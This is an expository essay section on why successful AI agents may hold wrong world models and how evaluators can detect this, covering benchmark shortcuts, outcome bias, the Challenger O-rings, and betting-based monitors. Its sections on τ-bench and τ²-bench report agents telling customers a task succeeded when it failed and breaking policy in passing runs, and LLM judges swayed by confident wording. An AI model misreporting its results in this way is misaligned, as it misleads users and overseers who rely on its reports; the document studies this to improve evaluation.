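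Grimm and colleagues prove that a false model leads to the same plan as the true one if the two are equivalent for all policies and for every value function that arises during planning. As the sets of policies and value functions grow, fewer false models remain equivalent, until only the true one is left. A larger set doesn't always rule out more models, because a value function that is a weighted sum of functions already in the set excludes nothing new. If the number of actions is finite, a set with no more policies than actions is enough, as long as the policies together cover every action in every state. A single policy leaves the effects of the other actions undetermined, whatever value functions are added.

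Grimm and colleagues see MuZero, a successful planning program from DeepMind, as an application of this principle. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating policies it was not trained on, which limits how much planning can improve on what the program already does. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its learned preferences steer the search towards actions where the model is more accurate.

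### Harmless and latent errors

The cost of a wrong model m depends on the goal g and the environment e:

cost(m, g, e) = payoff of the best permitted policy − payoff of the policy that the agent chooses using m

An error is *harmless* over a set of conditions if this cost is zero for every goal, environment and range of permitted policies in the set. It is *latent* if it is harmless over the conditions the agent has met so far, but not over those the agent may meet later.

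Suppose the door's sensor works and the door opens on 98 of every 100 approaches, whether or not the robot beeps. The robot's model gives the door a 2 per cent chance of opening on a silent approach. A delivery is worth 1 point, and handing the parcel to a porter is worth 0.5. The building's rule that robots must beep applies only in the first row.

| Conditions | Robot's choice and payoff | Best choice and payoff | Cost per parcel |
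|---|---|---|---|
| The rules require a beep | Beep, 0.98 | Beep, 0.98 | 0 |
| New policy: silence is allowed, and a beep uses power worth 0.05 | Beep, 0.93 | Silence, 0.98 | 0.05 |
| New goal: deliver without noise | Porter, 0.5 | Silence, 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Altered environment: the speaker breaks | Porter, 0.5 | Silence, 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Altered environment: the robot learns that the sensor is dead | Beep, 0 | Porter, 0.5 | 0.5 |

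Only the dead sensor leads to an observation the robot did not expect. In the three rows above it, the false belief is self-confirming, so it may keep hurting the robot's performance. The objection holds for errors that are harmless in every situation an agent will ever face. But past successes cannot show that an error is harmless in this way, because they cover only past conditions.

### Which successes count

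A success is evidence for a model only if an agent with a wrong model would have been less likely to succeed, so one more ordinary delivery adds no evidence. New goals test the model further if they depend on different effects of the agent's actions, and long goals do so because small errors in a probability add up over many steps.

Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to achieve new goals in a fixed one. Success under changed conditions can therefore reveal things about its model that success at new goals cannot. Suppose a lamp above the door always lights up when the motor starts. A robot could achieve every goal in the building without knowing whether the lamp triggers the motor or the motor lights the lamp, but it would need to know if somebody removed the bulb.

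Ordinary evaluations meet few of the theorems' conditions. They usually report a raw success rate, and an evaluator can't calculate δ from that without also knowing the best possible rate. If an agent succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks, δ could be zero or 0.2, even if its performance relative to the best possible is the same on every task. Many tasks also involve steps that the agent can't undo, such as sending a payment, and facts that it can't see.

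Success at a long task is weaker evidence of a correct model than one might infer from the theorem. In the recovery procedure, a goal of depth 41 tests a single transition 20 times and makes the agent compare two probabilities. An agent that books a trip in 41 steps may use most of its actions only once, and may succeed without knowing how likely any of them was to work.

In games without chance, every transition probability P is 0 or 1, so the error bound falls to zero. An agent that is competent at all goals up to even a modest depth must therefore have every transition exactly right. But Opus 4.7 had shown only that it could achieve one goal, clearing the first level of ka59. It had not shown, for example, that it could make a chosen character move or stay still on request, which would have tested its theory of what a click does.

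The theorems also rely on giving the agent a series of explicit goals and comparing its choices. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are given no explicit goal and have only their own history, so whatever they know about their current environment must be in memory. Language model agents are often in this position. To learn what such an agent believes, an evaluator has to vary its history as well as its task.

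## Why evaluators overlook wrong models in successful agents

Most evaluators simply run an agent on a set of tasks and count how many it completes. Suppose a delivery robot makes 300 deliveries without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^300, and this falls to 5 per cent when

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/300 = 0.01

An evaluator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the robot fails on no more than about 1 trip in 100, if future trips come from the same mix as the 300. If the speaker breaks on one trip in 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that the evaluator never sees what the robot does without it during the test. In a second building, where 5 per cent of trips require silence, a robot that trusts its beep would fail on at least 5 per cent of trips. Another 3,000 deliveries in the first building would lower the upper bound on the failure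 rate there to about 0.1 per cent, but the evaluator would know no more about the second building.

### False beliefs in winning runs

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count of false beliefs in winning agents. The researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they played 25 ARC-AGI-3 games and collected public records of language model agents playing the same games. In 119 of the agents' runs, the agent won the whole game using a *harness*, a program around the model that manages things like memory and planning. These runs contained 593 false conclusions about how a game worked, about five per win. The agents later corrected 451 of them, but the researchers found no correction for the other 142, about a quarter.

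Two of the researchers first listed 354 mechanisms, using the games' source code and replays. A belief counted as an error only if the player had accepted it and it conflicted with how the game worked, so tentative guesses didn't count. A correction had to replace that same belief. GPT-5.6 Sol helped to label when players recognised each mechanism and why they acted. In spot checks, 97 of 100 recognition labels and all 30 purpose labels were correct. Liu and colleagues give no such figure for the error labels, which makes the figure of 593 less certain.

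The 142 uncorrected errors are also not a count of false beliefs that agents still held when they won, because an agent may have dropped a belief without writing that down. Some errors may have concerned rules the agent didn't need. The study shows that the ka59 run, in which Opus 4.7 cleared a level with a false theory of what a click does, was not a rare accident, but not that winning made any of the beliefs stronger.

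In 144 winning runs by 64 people, the researchers found only 15 false conclusions, and the players corrected 11 of them. One player of the game cn04 thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then discovered that clicking its white endpoint was enough.

These figures don't show that people form fewer false beliefs than agents. The agents wrote their rules down in code and notes, where an annotator can check them, while people left much of their thinking unsaid. People also gave vaguer descriptions, which are harder to prove wrong. Half of the human runs included a description of a mechanism that left out details, compared with 14 per cent of the agents' runs. The agents also used different models and computing budgets, which the researchers did not control.

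The written record can also omit things an agent knows. GPT-6 Astra completed all 25 games with the adapter that preserves its reasoning, but its public record showed that it had recognised only 41 per cent of the main mechanisms it could have observed. With notes alone, it completed only 12 games, but its record showed that it had recognised 78 per cent. An evaluator may therefore find few false statements in a record because it contains few statements of any kind. A correct statement also does not guarantee that the agent will keep the belief. With notes alone, Astra later drifted away from 55 of the 221 main mechanisms it had recognised.

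### A test that hardly requires looking

Evaluators can also misjudge what a test requires. A typical task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. For *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that succeeds while doing very little of what such a task seems to require: looking for the bowl, noticing it, and keeping track of what each action did. The script visits the places in a room in a fixed order, based on where such objects usually were in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the target is there, and once it finds it, it carries out a fixed sequence of actions. It solved all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average. The benchmark's own expert program solves 90.3 per cent.

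At every step, trained agents receive a list of available actions, which includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is in that cabinet. A version of the script that read only this list, and not the description of the room, also solved all 134 games.

To find out which input real agents use, Chen and Chen altered the descriptions and the list separately. They tested six small open models, four of them trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning. These are the results for the strongest, which has 7 billion parameters:

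| Change to the game | Success on unseen games |
|---|---|
| None | 91.8% |
| Descriptions removed | 74.6% |
| False "take" actions added to the list | 83.6% |
| Both of these changes | 23.9% |
| 30% of object-handling actions fail without changing anything | 87.3% |
| False hint about where the target is | 64.9% |

The agent needed accurate information in only one of the two inputs. Its success rate in the unaltered game would be the same whichever input it relied on.

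A separate test measured whether the agent used feedback on its actions. Chen and Chen changed one piece of the input so that a different next action became correct, and computed

responsiveness = P(newly correct action, after the change) − P(same action, before the change)

When the report of a successful action was replaced with "Nothing happens.", the agent scored 0.03 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the change and 1 means following it completely. In complete games with silent failures, it repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It usually discovered the failure later, when the next action it wanted was unavailable, and this added 7.4 steps per game. Its success rate fell by less than 5 points, so an evaluator who looked only at that rate would barely have noticed. The simple script's success rate fell to 33.6 per cent under the same failures, and returned to 100 per cent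 once the script retried every action that had produced "Nothing happens."

The agent acted as though its actions always worked. In the unaltered games they nearly always do, so ordinary testing can't expose this latent error. The error may come from a lack of practice, since the agent had probably never encountered silent failures in training. Chen and Chen suggest testing this by training a comparison agent on altered games. Their results come from small models with one run per game, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The finding about the benchmark doesn't depend on any model, because the script doesn't contain one.

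### Rule-breaking that the final state doesn't show

Many benchmarks grade an agent mainly on the final state of its environment. In τ-bench, for example, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and the grader checks whether the database ends up as it should. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined runs that had passed to see whether the agent had followed company policy, described it accurately, reported data correctly, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successful runs contained at least one violation.

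False statements about policy are the closest of these violations to a wrong world model. An agent might wrongly believe that the airline never refunds a certain fare, tell the customer so, and then make the booking change the customer settles for. If that change matches the expected result, the run counts as a success. Other violations, such as leaving a question unanswered, may not involve a false belief, so the range doesn't estimate how often agents succeed with wrong models. The range also depends on GPT-5's judgments, including those of its own runs.

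An average success rate can hide differences between tasks, even when violations are ignored. GPT-5 succeeded in 79 per cent of its runs on the shop tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all four attempts on about 39 per cent of tasks (0.79⁴). Instead it did so on 58 per cent and failed all four attempts on 8 per cent, so it was dependable on some tasks and consistently failed others. When Cao and colleagues counted only successes without violations, no model succeeded in all four attempts on more than 24 per cent of tasks.

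### Failures that agents report as successes

An agent may also report that it has completed a task when it has failed. An airline agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database shows none. The customer leaves satisfied, and no one investigates. This differs from succeeding with a wrong model, but it can lead to a wrong model if the agent stores the failed method in its experience memory.

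*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents do this on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping.

| Setting | Failed runs examined | Reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |

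The percentages are shares of failures. False reports of success occurred in about 6 per cent of all 9,876 runs on τ²-bench. The AppWorld figure covers only agent designs that sometimes admit failure, and only runs in which the agent stated a result. It also comes from older models such as GPT-4o. False reports may be so rare in the telecom tasks because the simulated customer can check the state of the system. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one set of tasks, which also differs from the rest in other ways.

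Companies often use a language model to judge whether an agent has succeeded. Advani gave five models the records of τ²-bench runs and tried five sets of instructions. The best combination reached an AUC of only 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Giving the judges the full specification of the task did not help. Confident language tended to raise their ratings, regardless of what had actually happened. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs that ended with phrases like "successfully updated" 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure.

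The evidence from AppWorld is less convincing. Advani tested whether judges could tell false reports of success from admitted failures, and the best AUC was 0.54. But both kinds of run had failed, so a perfect judge would mark both as failures and have an AUC of about 0.5.

Judges do better with more information. The judge in Hippo had the official result and the reference answer, and it identified lucky successes on WebArena fairly reliably. Advani's judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may be harder to fool. A simple statistical classifier based on word counts did better than all of Advani's judges on τ²-bench, with an AUC of about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged a tenth of the runs, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, though half of its flags were false alarms. It did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail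 ones, or the reverse.

### Outcome bias

People also judge decisions by how they turned out, even when they believe they shouldn't. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students read about medical decisions and rated the quality of the thinking behind them from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician decides on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the decision and the information behind it were the same. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

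Because the students might have thought the physician knew something they didn't, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with bets on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can know more than the odds. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The bet's result affected ratings even when he took the $200. Participants rated that decision 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

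In the last of the five experiments, the bias led people to prefer the worse decision maker. Students imagined a partner who was betting for both of them on drawing a red card. The partner first chose a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. Switching is sensible after a loss but a mistake after a win, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has more red than black. But of the students whose partner won both times, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of those whose partner lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

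The original samples were small, but the main finding has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings after success and failure differed by roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, more than in the original. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64.

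Evaluators of agents are often in the same position as these participants. Suppose two robots both note that the beep opens the door, and one fails because it encounters a dead sensor. The evaluator may decide that the unlucky robot has a bad model and leave the other's notes uncorrected.

### When outcomes are fair evidence

Baron and Hershey designed their experiments so that participants had all the relevant information the decision maker had. They accept that outcomes are legitimate evidence when the evaluator knows less than the decision maker. For example, a patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can sensibly ask how many earlier patients survived. Most evaluators of neural networks are in a similar position, since they can't read the agent's model directly.

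An outcome's value as evidence depends on how often a wrong model would have produced it. Suppose an evaluator thinks the robot is equally likely to have the right model or a wrong one that relies on the beep. If the speaker again fails on one trip in twenty, the right model delivers on 98 per cent of trips and the wrong one on about 93 per cent. By Bayes' rule, one delivery raises the probability of the right model only from 50 to 51 per cent, while one failure lowers it to 22 per cent. After 58 deliveries in a row, the evaluator can be 95 per cent sure that the model is right. But if the speaker never fails during the test, the deliveries don't favour either model.

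Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, answered Hershey and Baron, who had returned to the subject in 1992. By Lipshitz's account, they objected that research on judgement by outcomes had failed to establish that it is a bias. He replied that this objection commits a probabilistic form of affirming the consequent. Even if good decisions usually lead to good outcomes, a good outcome need not usually come from a good decision, because bad decisions may lead to good outcomes just as often. Both sides are partly right about the robot. Judging it by its deliveries is reasonable if the speaker sometimes fails but a mistake if it never does, and the evaluator may not know which is true. An evaluator who can read the robot's notes has less need for the delivery count and less excuse for relying on it.

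### Near misses

Sometimes an agent succeeds only because a danger happened not to cause harm. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations learn less from such near misses than from failures because managers count near misses as successes and feel safer, even though the calculated risk may not have changed. In one of their experiments, all participants received the same data on failures, and one group also received a paragraph about near misses. In such studies, people who know about near misses tend to take more risk.

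The mistake is easier to see if one splits the risk in two:

P(disaster) = P(danger arises) × P(disaster, once it has arisen)

A near miss is evidence that a hazard is less likely to cause a failure than one feared, but also that hazards arise more often. Someone who records only "success" takes account of only the good news. If reliable failure data already exist, one more near miss should change the risk estimate very little.

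The behaviour also occurs outside the laboratory. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from the 1970s suggesting that people who escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse. In a later paper, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

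### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces how both organisations responded as the evidence of damage grew.

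| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | The joint opened under pressure instead of closing | Kept the basic design |
| November 1981 | The second flight eroded a ring by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | The second ring could not be relied on as a backup | Waived the requirement for a backup |
| February 1984 | A flight eroded rings in two joints | Accepted further erosion |
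| April 1985 | A flight eroded a second ring as well | Restricted launches, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row |

The decision in 1984 rested on a calculation that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed. The routine check of the rings may have added to the damage. Before each launch, technicians forced air into the joints to look for leaks, and engineers came to suspect that the air blew holes in the protective putty that could let hot gas reach the rings. During the first nine flights, when technicians used lower pressures, only one of the joints between booster segments showed ring damage. After they doubled the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the flights had damage or leaks in those joints.

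In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, examined the officials' reasoning. They noted that the erosion on an earlier flight had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The crack means the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. A formula that predicted the erosion gave little reassurance, because its curve missed some of the data by a factor of two.

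Feynman also reports that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the programme's twenty-fifth flight, after 24 successes. By the calculation used for the 300 deliveries, 24 successes rule out only loss rates above about 12 per cent, and supporting the managers' figure would take some 300,000 flights without a loss. The eroded rings were better evidence of the risk than the count of flights, but officials treated the flights' success as a reason to accept the erosion.

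Factors other than past success also influenced these decisions. Cost had weighed heavily in the choice of Thiokol, engineers disagreed about how far the joints opened, and the senior managers who approved the last launch did not know about the launch restriction or its six waivers. The commission also judged these decisions after seven people had died, when outcome bias would make them look worst. But engineers at NASA had called the design unacceptable in writing by 1979, two years before the first flight, so the case against it doesn't depend on hindsight. Baron and Hershey, writing two years after the accident, observed that commissions of inquiry seldom look into decisions that turned out well. NASA had the first eroded ring after the shuttle's second flight, but the commission did not examine it until after the twenty-fifth.

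## Detecting a wrong model in a working agent

The shuttle's second flight succeeded, but an O-ring eroded, contrary to what the designers had predicted. An evaluator who compares what an agent expected with what it observed can find errors in the agent's model while the agent is still succeeding.

### Betting against the agent's predictions

The agent first has to record, before each action, how likely it thinks each result is. Suppose it expects a certain step to work 95 per cent of the time, and a monitor suspects that the true rate is 80 per cent. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each step multiplies it by

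P(result | monitor's suspicion) / P(result | agent's model)

In this sequential likelihood-ratio test, each success multiplies the score by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and each failure multiplies it by 0.20/0.05, or 4. Ba's agents used a similar ratio to choose between their own models, but here someone outside the agent can calculate it.

The monitor may check the score after every step and stop at any time. If the agent's 95 per cent is right, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.80/0.95) + 0.05 × 4 = 1, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with £1 and stops on reaching £100 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of getting there, because otherwise the bets would be profitable on average. In general, if the agent is right, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). An ordinary significance test lacks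 this protection, so repeating one at the 1 per cent level after every step will eventually produce a false alarm.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys the methods built on this idea. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that Ville's inequality by itself justifies stopping or continuing, but not changing the later experiment or the bet.

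If the step really works 80 per cent of the time, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.80 × ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) ≈ 0.14

per step. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, measured in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A score of 100 requires ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which takes about 33 steps. A monitor that has no particular rate in mind can average the ratio over every rate from 0 to 1, and then needs about 47.

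Rare errors take much longer to find. If the step is less reliable than the agent's model predicts in only 1 per cent of situations, a monitor already set to watch those situations needs 33 visits to them, or about 3,300 steps. If the monitor has to watch 100 equally common kinds of situation, it can split its £1 equally among them, but the penny on the faulty kind must grow 10,000-fold. This takes about 66 visits to that kind, or 6,600 steps.

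Prediction monitoring can reveal errors about what an agent does and sees, but it can't show that a self-confirming belief like the delivery robot's is wrong, because the agent avoids the situations that would expose the error.

### Alarms in practice

*E-valuator* (2025) applies this kind of test to language model agents. After each step, a second program scores the run so far, and the monitor compares how likely those scores are in failed runs and in successful ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the exact guarantee weakens in practice because it depends on the sample of past runs used for calibration. *E-valuator* also looks for runs heading for failure, and a run that is about to succeed through a false belief should look like any other success. To find wrong models, a monitor has to test predictions about the observations along the way.

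Alarms can also be too frequent. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) describes tests of detectors designed to limit false alarms. The tests used real streams of forecasts, whose data did not satisfy the assumptions behind the detectors' guarantee. The detectors went off in all 135 runs at every threshold tried, and the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage. The paper recommends counting how often a monitor fires on clean data before relying on it.

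An alarm can be correct and still concern a trivial error. If an agent predicts a rate of 95 per cent and the true rate is 94, the version of the test that averages over all rates will typically raise an alarm after about 10,000 steps. The alarm shows that the prediction is wrong, but not that the error does any harm.

An agent's actions may also depend little on the forecasts it records. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models that work with images and text a simulator they could use before acting. In the games and robot tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Some models used it in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and models misused about 15 per cent of the predictions they got. Most models outside the GPT-5 family did slightly worse on these tasks when they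 had access to the simulator. These were mostly 2025 models, but the result is a reason to require a forecast before every action and to avoid assuming that the agent relies on that forecast.

### Removing the step that gets the credit

To test a self-confirming belief, someone has to make the agent do what it would not do by itself. The simplest way is to repeat a success without the step the agent thinks caused it. If the delivery robot approaches silently and the door opens, the beep was unnecessary.

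If the door stays shut without the beep, the beep may still not be the cause. Perhaps the robot stops for two seconds to beep, and a slow sensor needs those two seconds. A third trial, in which the robot stops silently for two seconds, would show whether the pause alone is enough to open the door.

Removing a step shows whether it is necessary, but not whether it has any effect. A door with both a microphone and a motion sensor would open for a silent robot, even though the robot would be right to believe that beeping opens it. The evaluator can check for an effect by keeping the step and removing everything else. The sensor in the office responds to anything within two metres, so the robot could beep from three metres away to test the beep alone.

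One silent approach to the robot's door is nearly decisive, but smaller effects take far more trials to detect. If a step raises the success rate from 90 to 95 per cent, an evaluator needs more than 400 trials with it and more than 400 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An evaluator may also want to choose each trial after seeing the last. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) handles this with *e-values*, a general form of the betting score whose limit on false alarms holds however the evaluator picks the tests.

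This method works best when the agent credits its success to a particular step. It won't show what actually opens the door, and it requires a task that someone can safely repeat. For example, nobody should withhold a patient's medicine just to test whether an agent was right about it.

### Questions the task did not ask

An evaluator who doesn't know which belief to suspect can ask more general questions about the environment, such as whether the robot could still reach every office if its speaker broke, or whether it would notice if somebody had changed one of the building's rules that morning. The evaluator can't answer either question from a delivery log.

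*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) turns such questions into tests that a computer can score. An agent first explores a small grid world for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward, and may reset the world at any time. It then faces one of three challenges: choosing which of six pictures fills a hidden part of the final scene, reporting the first moment a rule changes, or reaching a target arrangement without using the reset. Each of the 43 worlds has all three challenges. The agent doesn't know in advance which part of the scene will be hidden, which rule will change or what the target will be, so it can't prepare by learning a single routine.

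The researchers tested 517 people and five leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better in every world and on every type of challenge, although the comparison favored them because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. People also explored differently. They reset every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to check whether a result holds.

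Warrier and colleagues also read the models' reasoning. Sometimes a model noticed that what it saw in the test contradicted a rule it had learned while exploring, but still used the old rule to make its prediction. They give examples of this but don't report how common it was. The scores are also too old to show what the models of late 2026 can do.

Such questions can expose false beliefs, including self-confirming ones, about situations the agent has never met. However, the evaluator must be able to copy and alter the environment, and the questions miss any error they don't test. A wrong answer also doesn't show which belief was wrong, whereas the choices between goals described earlier can isolate a single probability.

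### Maps of Manhattan

An evaluator can check whether the answers of a network that has learned from examples are consistent with one another, even though the network may have no readable rules and no goals of its own. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and turns such as "north" or "south-east". The network trained on shortest routes gave a legal next turn almost every time, and 97 per cent of its complete routes were the shortest possible.

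An agent's legal moves are weak evidence that its world model is correct. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet more than 99 per cent of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore compared longer sequences of turns. Two routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination should allow the same onward routes. The *compression* score measures how well the network's predictions match this. If two routes lead to different places, some onward routes should be possible from only one of those places, and the *distinction* scores measure how well the network identifies them. A correct map would score 1 on every measure. The network that produced excellent shortest routes scored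 0.10 for compression and identified only 20 per cent of the onward routes that distinguish one place from another.

This mattered when the researchers replaced some of the network's chosen turns with the legal turns to which it assigned the lowest probability. Replacing 1 per cent of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99 to 66 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent reduced it to 6 per cent.

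A third network, trained on random walks through the city, handled detours much better. But the map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that this network also lacked a coherent map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside that network. They could tell from its internal activity which intersection the taxi was at, with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They also changed the network's internal record of the taxi's position to a different intersection next to the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the right turn for the new position, so it was using the map as well as storing it.

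The network lost track of its position. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and on long trips far from the destination, the signal for the current position weakens until another intersection's signal can mask it. When Beckmann and colleagues continually strengthened the correct signal, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under heavy detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Both remained well short of perfect, so this repair fixed only some of the failures.

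The networks trained on shortest routes lacked a good map, so their errors can't be explained by their losing track of their position on one. The last column shows the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify from internal activity. The other results are from Vafa and colleagues.

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes when half of all turns are forced detours | Intersections identifiable inside |
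|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random | 0.50 | 93% | 99.6% |

So the networks trained to find the best routes had the worst maps. Consistency tests can expose such errors without access to a network's internals, but they can't distinguish a wrong map from a correct one that the network uses badly, and the two problems need different repairs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a network trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The paper also uses shorter test trips, so that poor long-range planning is less likely to be mistaken for a bad map. Among the networks Beckmann and colleagues compared, one trained to make both predictions represented the streets best.

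### Orbits without gravity

Another way to find out what a network has learned is to give it a small amount of data about a new task and see how it fills in the rest. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted where a planet would go next with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law depends on the masses of the planet and sun and the distance between them.

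The network's force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force depended only on a mass and not on distance. When they applied the same search to a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

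Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. The original set-up divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave no indication that neighbouring bins were close together. They instead fed in the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training so that small mistakes would not build up. The result then depended on how many past positions the network received. With only the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999), whereas with 100 it represented the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly.

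The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits better, so an evaluator who compared only predictions would have preferred it despite its poorer account of gravity. Fitting an ellipse works well as long as planets follow ellipses, as Kepler found, but it offers no obvious way to work out what happens when a passing star disturbs a planet's orbit. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the later one used simpler data and looked for forces inside the network without training it on a new task.

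A test like this can show that a network's knowledge won't carry over to new problems. The evaluator has to already know the correct structure, which is easy for planets but harder for an office building or a market.

### Predicted and realised gains

An agent that plans gives the evaluator another prediction to check, namely how well its chosen plan will turn out:

gap = average of (gain the model predicted for the chosen plan − gain the agent achieved)

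Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured something similar in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. They used language models to imagine how a game would develop. A separate program, trained to imitate human players, chose the agent's orders on the imagined boards. The researchers then replayed those orders in the real game engine, where the opponents responded to the true board. The agent succeeded if it still had at least its initial number of supply centres after ten phases. These are the success rates over 500 starting positions:

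| Language model | Others' orders hidden: imagined | Others' orders hidden: replayed | Others' orders given: imagined | Others' orders given: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |

When the same program played directly in the engine, it succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Part of the shortfall arose because the replayed orders could not adapt to the real game, which affected both conditions. But the plans were greatly overestimated only when the language models had to guess what the other players would do. GPT-6 Luna's low score of 18.2 per cent has another cause, as it often failed to produce a valid board through to the end.

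In this experiment nobody picked a plan because it looked good, so the optimism came from how the models imagined the opponents. Picking the best-looking plan adds a second source of optimism. Suppose an agent compares ten plans whose true values have a standard deviation of 1 point, and its model's estimates have independent random errors with the same standard deviation. On average, the plan with the highest estimate looks 2.2 points better than a typical plan but is only 1.1 points better. This happens because a plan is more likely to come top if its error is positive, even though the model doesn't favour any plan in advance. With more plans to choose from, the winner's error tends to be larger.

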